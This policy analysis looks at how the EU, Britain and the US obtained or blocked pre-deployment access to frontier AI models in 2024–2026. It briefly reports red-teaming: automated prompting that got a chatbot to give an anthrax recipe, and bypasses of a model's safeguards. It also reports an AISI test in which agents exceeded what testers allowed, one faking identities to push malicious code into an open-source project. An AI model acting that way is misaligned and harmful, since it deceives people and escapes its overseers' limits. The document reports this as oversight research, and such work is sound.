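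But a fine takes time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let the developer's representatives see the file. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that refused access in the week before a launch would have been selling the model for months by the time it paid anything.

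### Whether these powers reach an unreleased model

When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. If so, the EU would have a legal right to the access that the United States gets by agreement. The Act's text gives this reading only limited support.

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means making them available there for the first time. A model is "made available" when it is supplied for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under a recital, the duties on developers should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the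 market". Article 92 has no clause that overrides any of this. It gives the AI Office a power over a "provider", which the Act defines, for a model, as someone who develops it and places it on the market.

These definitions matter most when a release comes in stages. Suppose one of the forty organisations that receive Heron on 1 May is a bank in Frankfurt. The developer has then supplied Heron for use in the EU in the course of its business, so the Act very likely applies from that day, a month before the public launch. If all forty are American and use Heron only in the United States, the model reaches the EU market on 1 June at the earliest. A developer could therefore delay the AI Office's right to test by excluding European organisations from the early release.

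Officials have also described the law in ways that are easy to misread. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stated that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market. That is roughly correct, but the developer has to carry out the evaluations. A developer that skips them is in breach from its first day of sales, and the AI Office can later investigate what happened before the launch.

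There are some arguments for a wider reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale, and the second ground in Article 92 concerns systemic risks without mentioning the market. On its face, the July regulation also includes a power to stop a launch. It allows urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds a breach at first sight.

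The interim power is probably narrower than it looks. "Making available" covers every later supply of a model as well as the first, so the Commission could use those words to halt sales of a model already on the market. It would also have to find a breach, which is difficult if the developer's duties begin only when it places the model on the market. A procedural regulation cannot extend the scope of the Act it rests on, and a developer that argued this before the Court of Justice might well win.

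A more promising argument for early access concerns models that a company uses internally before release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. If internal use triggered the Act, the AI Office could potentially have asked for the model during that period. Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, considers the question open but finds several ways the Act might cover internal use.

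One argument relies on a recital of the EU AI Act, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to their obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise does not extend the exemption to systemic-risk models.

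A developer might reply that a model it uses to improve its next model is exempt, because the Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He cites an EU chemicals law that makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions in quantities below one tonne a year. A company that uses a model to run much of its engineering would find it hard to describe that use as laboratory work.

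A bigger problem for the argument is that the definition refers to a company's own use *in the Union*. If only engineers in San Francisco use Heron, the developer has not obviously put anything into service in Europe. A separate clause covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU. That clause might help if European staff used Heron's output, but relying on it adds another contestable step to the argument.

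On the most natural reading, the AI Office has a strong right to test a model from its first supply in the EU and at best an arguable right before that. The market view can still be correct, because a power that begins at launch may persuade a developer to cooperate earlier. If officials can demand the weights on 2 June and ask for a recall in July, the developer has a good reason to find out in April what would worry them, since delaying a launch usually costs less than recalling a product.

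### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance. The Code's safety chapter goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is no riskier than a comparable one that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to models after launch, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

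In most cases this should give outside evaluators access to a model before its public release. But the developer chooses the evaluators, so the Code doesn't guarantee that a government will be among them. The developer might pick METR, another private firm or perhaps AISI, and it has no duty to pick the AI Office.

The AI Office does get documents early. Signatories agree to prepare a report for the office on each model before placing it on the market. According to Pistillo, the report covers how the developer uses the model in building and overseeing other models, and describes in general terms how the developer plans to develop the model further over the next six months. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

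Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Article 55* still requires a developer that doesn't sign to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the law. That developer isn't bound by the Code's specific promise about outside evaluators, unless the Commission decides that nothing less would be adequate.

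### Four months of enforcement

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission says these dialogues are still its first choice and that it may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient.

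The AI Office quickly used one of those powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found the "simple request for information" less simple than its title suggests. He had found the office very cooperative before August, and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

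These requests were for information rather than models. They may be routine supervision or a first step towards an evaluation, since one of the two grounds in Article 92 requires the Commission to find such information insufficient.

Testing a frontier model takes specialists, and the EU has been slow to hire them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. That is far smaller than AISI's technical team but about the size of CAISI, so the unit could do useful work, particularly if it hires outside experts. However, CAISI can also borrow evaluators from the rest of the US government.

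In its action plan of 7 July, the Commission acknowledged that Europe needed more. It promised a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which would cover cybersecurity, support the AI Office and start work in 2027. So for at least its first few months, the office has had a legal right to inspect a model's weights without the full team it thinks it needs to do so. This weakens the EU's leverage, despite the large fines. In the earlier formula, a developer that doubts whether officials could carry out a demanding evaluation will put p, the chance of punishment, lower than it would from the legal text alone. Slow or careless testers would also raise G, what the developer loses by granting access.

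### How ENISA got Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The best-known European dispute over access in 2026 involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office. It began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it only to selected partners. No EU body had access, and the Commission spent the following months asking for it.

On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic declined to attend, citing the short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with the company had not produced access, according to LaCasse. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. In May, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna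 Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get the model.

George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to the company's own cyber-capable model. He said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were "properly defended". At that point, the AI Office could not yet fine anyone under these rules.

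Anthropic made its own offer in June, giving ENISA the chance to use its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides were now discussing how ENISA could use the model securely. The Commission's spokesman welcomed the news and said it was important to understand the model's risks clearly, but a source at ENISA cautioned that access was not yet confirmed. The talks took most of the summer, and during that time the US export directive cut off access to Mythos for nearly three weeks.

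On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning about its cyber abilities, and ENISA had access within about a week. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA also had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That was five months after Anthropic's first announcement and about three months after it offered access.

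The Commission's confirmation covered Mythos 5 but did not mention Mythos 5.1, a restricted version with different safeguards that Anthropic had released separately. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had specified which configuration ENISA was using. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ENISA's testers saw what the model could do or mainly what its safeguards allowed.

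The Next Web presented the episode as one of the first examples of the AI Act working as intended. It credited Article 55 with letting regulators examine models, but that article puts duties on developers. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access, and ENISA enforces neither article. The Commission could in principle appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf, but its spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a formal demand.

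The law may still have played a part. Anthropic knew from May that officials intended to use the powers they would gain in August if necessary, and the agency got the model less than six weeks after those powers began. A company might prefer to give a cybersecurity agency access on agreed terms rather than wait for the AI Office to ask for the weights. Developers seem to bargain with the US government in the same way, knowing that it could use stronger powers.

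The order of events fits political pressure at least as well. Anthropic made its offer in June, weeks after the hearing and the letter, and about two months before anyone could have fined it for refusing. The later delay seems to have come at least partly from the difficulty of arranging secure access. If the delay was due to a lack of suitable arrangements on the European side, giving the AI Office its powers earlier would not have helped much.

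The law alone does not explain why OpenAI cooperated sooner than Anthropic. Both companies faced the same law, deadline and European market, but OpenAI volunteered in May and delivered its September model within days, while Anthropic took until September to deliver a model it had announced in April. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look helpful while a rival was under attack, and European governments and utilities are potential customers. Anthropic had judged its model too dangerous for general release and faced an export directive from its own government. In the formula, B was probably larger for OpenAI and G was probably larger for Anthropic.

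Most plausibly, the developers' own interests decided how fast each moved, while pressure from the Parliament and the Commission's approaching powers made a permanent refusal unattractive to Anthropic. The Commission has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement. If a developer later refused access and the Commission issued a formal demand under Article 92, the outcome would be much better evidence of what the law can do alone.

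ENISA did not have pre-deployment access in either case. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Anthropic's approved partners had been using Mythos 5 since June. ENISA could use both models to look for weaknesses in European networks, but it was too late to influence either release. It also cannot order changes if it finds something alarming. The AI Office can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92, so it would probably have to test the model again itself or use its separate power to restrict sales.

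## The case that skill and trust can replace both

Britain's AISI published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, while the EU's ENISA waited five months to test a version of it. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. No British law required Anthropic to provide it. Anthropic has its headquarters in California, and Britain's population of about 69 million is less than a sixth of the EU's.

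Supporters of the British approach think developers give AISI early access because its testers find flaws that companies want to fix before launch, and keep the companies' secrets. People are also more likely to believe a company's claim that its model is dangerous, or safe enough to sell, if a government laboratory has checked it. In the earlier formula, L is close to zero, but B is high and G is low.

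Britain has spent heavily to make AISI useful to developers. The government has backed it with £360 million, according to The Star, and it has hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agencies. Pay for most staff is capped at £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, told Perrigo in 2024 that AISI was probably "the best single place that you could go to" for tests across a range of frontier risks.

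This explanation fits 2026 much better than it fits AISI's first months, when most developers did not let it in.

### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

In May 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each to let his government test new models before release. No other country had such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

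Officials had negotiated those words without settling what they meant in practice. They then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. The weights were the companies' most valuable property, and a company that gave them to one government would find it harder to refuse the next. Officials dropped the request once they saw they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted they should not have asked.

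AISI and the companies agreed on how to keep the tests confidential. The companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not make testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives expert help with that could also give it with a dangerous virus. In August 2026, the European Commission gained a legal power to have logging switched off, whereas British officials had obtained a similar promise by negotiation.

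In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He said there that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. Ten companies and eleven governments, counting the EU as one, "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries" both before and after deployment.

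The text does not promise any particular model to any particular government. Its wording also favours host states, since most of the models in question were American. Other governments could take part "as appropriate", and they remained responsible for protecting their own citizens from models used on their territory.

### The complaints of 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted in its newsletter summary of the report that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have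 to follow American rules. Others in the industry worried about leaked secrets and delayed launches, which are both part of G.

It is less clear whether anyone had broken a promise. In the newsletter's comments, one reader suspected that there was never anything beyond the Bletchley statement, which commits developers to nothing specific. Another thought there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had broken its spirit. None of the companies seems to have told Politico that there was no commitment, though that would have been the obvious defence.

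The chair of the British House of Commons science committee said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models, UKAuthority reported in May. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The AI Security Institute (AISI) was more diplomatic, saying that month that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. That model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one of the first models AISI tested before release.

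At this point the evidence favoured the hosting view, because the only developer cooperating fully was headquartered in London. But AISI was less than a year old and had little skill to offer yet.

### The agreements that followed

Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its next major model, before the launch in June 2024. This is good evidence for the skill view, because Britain had passed no new law and Anthropic did not sign its agreement with the American institute until August. OpenAI later let AISI test its o1 model before release.

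As AISI grew more competent, it also began working with its American counterpart. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and, in AISI's words, to "share model access". They jointly tested a version of Claude and found that it beat every other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could routinely get around its safeguards. An American developer that worked with AISI was by then also helping its own government, which makes it harder to say how much of the cooperation AISI earned by itself.

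Written agreements with named companies came next. The AI Security Institute says the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere "all include commitments to work with AISI". The institute's partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data, joint publications and research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards, and CAISI announced its own Microsoft agreement the same day.

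A commitment to work with AISI is much weaker than a promise to deliver every new model 30 days before launch. In practice, AISI has had better access than the commitment's wording suggests. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that AISI received recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds Microsoft to that list. Meta and xAI are not on it, though both took part at Bletchley.

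Outsiders cannot work out what share of models AISI gets early. In January an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such things, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion is part of what attracts developers to AISI, but it also lets a company refuse access without the public finding out, which the MPs of 2024 had wanted to prevent.

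### What developers got from three evaluations

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before launch. If this account is right, it is the clearest example of a developer getting something from government testing that it would have wanted anyway.

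The Star describes how AISI's testers search for such flaws. When a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for making anthrax, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers pass their methods to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Private testers could do much of this work, though without AISI's access to government secrets about weapons.

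AISI's evaluation of Mythos in April 2026 gave Anthropic independent confirmation from a government laboratory that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, which a cynic could have dismissed as advertising. AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, though the network was small and weakly defended. Security experts cited the results widely.

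The timing of AISI's access is less clear for Mythos than for GPT-5. AISI published its results while Mythos was in restricted release, after Anthropic had announced the model's first users but before any public launch. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that AISI had engaged with Anthropic on Mythos before deployment. That suggests AISI had the model before those first users or at about the same time, but "engaged" could mean anything from a briefing to full access.

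On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated network. The network had been hardened and had no planted way in, but it also had no active defenders. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Both models broke in without help on every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. AISI concluded that this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models' cyber abilities.

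Both models were already on sale by then, so the report could not affect either launch. It gave OpenAI outside support for its rating and everyone else a reason to improve their defences. GPT-5 is the only known case of a developer changing a model before release because of what AISI found, though there may well be others, since AISI often keeps its results private.

### Google DeepMind's London office

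One objection is that Britain is itself a small host state, and that its success may owe more to hosting a developer than its officials acknowledge. Google DeepMind has its head office and many of its researchers in London, where British courts and police can reach them. DeepMind was also the first developer to give AISI early access, while its American competitors were still holding back.

But DeepMind's later conduct does not fit this explanation well. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and, by Google's own account, gave AISI the model only afterwards. Nolan (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it made at an international summit in 2024. British officials took no public action against the company. DeepMind did provide its next major model, Gemini 3, before deployment, according to the question that Narayan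 answered in January. Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic, whose headquarters are outside Britain's jurisdiction, had become regular partners.

Alphabet's control of DeepMind also limits Britain's hold over it. When the White House lifted its autumn restriction on sharing models with Britain, the Telegraph listed Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If that is accurate, an American request had applied to a laboratory headquartered in London.

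Hosting part of the industry can weaken a government's position too. TIME noted that AI companies can expand in Britain or pull out, and that British leaders hope they will help a struggling economy. DeepMind's presence probably helped AISI get started, mostly by supplying experienced staff. CEPA credits those hires with building trust among developers. There is little sign that Britain has ever used its legal power over DeepMind to get a model.

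### Access that a company can end

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI can no longer take the companies' goodwill for granted. They point to the 17 days in September and October when the White House had developers withhold new models from AISI. Researchers had already warned MPs in July that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). In August, by contrast, CEPA quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, calling its partnership with the American government "very robust".

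The best reply is that access has come back each time. Anthropic skipped AISI's testing for Claude 3 but returned with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few months later. DeepMind skipped it for Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned with Gemini 3. The autumn restriction ended after Narayan lobbied against it. Companies are unlikely to keep returning to a tester they find useless, and a developer that left permanently would lose those tests while its competitors kept them.

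Legal rights have not been obviously more reliable so far. The EU spent the spring of 2026 waiting for its enforcement powers, while AISI was publishing results on Mythos. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may have helped, as Bradley suggests. But being an ally was evidently not enough, since Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes, and neither had Mythos for safety testing in April.

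Still, in each of those cases AISI missed the chance to test the model in the weeks before launch, and the company suffered bad publicity at most. A government can accept missing an occasional model that does little harm, but missing a dangerous one is much harder to accept. A developer with something to hide also has the strongest reason to skip the test.

### Whether goodwill softens the findings

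An inspector who needs a company's permission to test its models may be tempted to go easy on the company. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Officials had similarly concluded from the argument over weights that keeping companies friendly was more valuable to them than a confrontation.

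AISI's published findings do not look lenient. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. In late July 2026 it conducted 122 cyber test runs on agents (AI systems that take a series of actions by themselves) powered by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs it recorded 19 actions that went beyond what the testers had allowed, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project.

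AISI published all this and named both models. Mythos 5 was already in restricted release and GPT-5.6 was more widely available, so this was not a pre-deployment test. But the results were embarrassing for both companies, and a tester that only wanted to please them could have kept quiet.

Goodwill could influence AISI in less visible ways. A report that a model is frighteningly good at hacking may even suit the developer, because some of its customers want a powerful model. It would be harder for AISI to publish a finding that a company had ignored a warning or should not release its model yet. AISI made no such public statement in any of the cases described here. It often does not disclose whether companies acted on its results, and The Star reports that AISI receives no information about how they train their best models.

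AISI may also ask for less than it would like. Irving said that it would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them, but it can only ask. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) disclaimed any wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". That is consistent with AISI's role from the start, so it doesn't show that the institute is timid. But an institute that cannot insist has good reason to choose requests that companies will accept, and the public sees only the result of that choice.

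### A British duty to submit models

British politicians have promised to put some of this into law since before AISI was a year old. Sunak's government said in 2024 that it planned "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI, but it lost the election that July. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had proposed a statutory code that February. It would have required companies to share test data and tell the government when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour's manifesto later promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models.

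Kyle's code, as described, would have given officials data about models rather than the models. In that respect it resembled Biden's reporting duty, and it would have given them less than AISI was already getting from some companies.

It never became law. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, did not explicitly commit to an AI bill (UKTN, 2024). The 2026 speech did not mention one, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

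Others wanted to move faster. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had praised AISI's work but called that same month for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access, or any action when a company and the government disagreed about a model's safety. Even if developers handed over every model on time, such a disagreement could still end without action.

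The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal testing duty on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. He said no country could pass one alone, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Officials reportedly also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

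Reynolds's argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Suppose Heron would earn its developer $200 million a year in Britain, and a legal duty to let AISI test it would cost the $15 million assumed earlier. The developer would hardly leave over that, especially if it already submits its models voluntarily. It might leave if it expected thirty other countries to copy the law, which would cost it another $450 million at the same rate. But leaving Britain would save that money only if it discouraged those countries from copying the law. A regulator that could delay Heron's launch worldwide might be a more serious threat, because the developer would lose sales everywhere for each week of delay.

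Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, but it might still be able to impose a narrow duty that wrote existing practice into law. The duty would matter most for companies like Meta and xAI, which are missing from the lists of regular partners. It would do less for AISI's relationship with companies that already cooperate. If a regulator could use AISI's results to fine those companies or stop a launch, they would have a reason to tell AISI's testers less. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI might reassure them, but only if they believed the two would not share what they learned.

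A law could instead apply while a model is being developed, as Kyle's proposed notice of planned systems would have done. That would suit early access better, because officials would not have to wait for a product to reach British customers. But the duty would fall mainly on Google DeepMind, which already submits its recent core models and could move some of its work to California.

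## Whether the host state can cut off other governments

Britain can use trust and the EU can use law to get early access, but only to models that American developers are free to share. If the US government can stop developers from sharing them, AISI and the AI Office have early access only for as long as American officials allow it. Supporters of the hosting view think this settles the argument. Their critics reply that using such a veto often would harm the United States too much.

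If a host state forbids sharing, R in the earlier formula stays mostly the same, because the developer still values AISI's tests and still fears a European fine. But G, what the developer stands to lose by granting access, now includes any punishment from the host state for disobeying, which could easily outweigh everything else.

The US government tried twice in 2026 to cut off other governments. In June it issued a legal order that covered nearly all foreigners, and by September it had made an informal request aimed at British testers.

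### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. The US government and AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

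At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

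Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and have it find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the order did not keep those particular abilities from foreign users.

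The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, so American customers also lost access to Fable.

The order did not cover an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which about 200 organisations had received, including the US government. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two American companies that kept it, the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. It also describes ENISA as cut off, but ENISA's access was still unconfirmed at that point, so the order probably interrupted a negotiation rather than ending access the agency already had.

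Access returned in stages, first to American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). These partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

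Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the order ended. Anthropic said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on expanding access to them. American officials thus kept some say over who got the model abroad after giving up the legal power they had used to control it. Foreign governments did eventually get access. On 4 August, AISI published results from its own tests of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. ENISA had the model by 10 September.

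By the end of June, the US government had also been promised more access for itself. Anthropic said it would give designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to have its technical staff available during the tests and to provide computing power for government research. In addition, it trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic might have offered some of this anyway, since it had been working with officials on the June executive order for ten weeks.

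### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export bureau impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it privately. He cited two authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

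Neither the regulation nor the Act easily fits the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers a defined set of countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, including allies. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

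American export rules may not treat typing a question into a model and reading the answer as an export at all. The rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even one in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

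The department's best reply is probably that a user can obtain some of what makes a model valuable through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that experts can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

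These doubts help testers who want shallow access much more than those who want deep access. AISI could argue that it imports nothing when it queries a model through an interface. It could hardly argue this about access to the weights, which the essay accepts probably does count as a release of technology. The Commission's July regulation lets it demand access to weights, so the deepest access available under European law is also the access that American export law most clearly covers.

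Legion LegalTech, a company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, leaving little time for a court to rule. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggested that other companies might also get faster results that way. Legal uncertainty gives a foreign government little protection if the developer would rather settle than go to court.

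### The models that AISI did not get

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

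AISI was not among the testers. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving it to similar American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed AISI, but it had also done so with Claude 3 in 2024. The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

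On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test these either.

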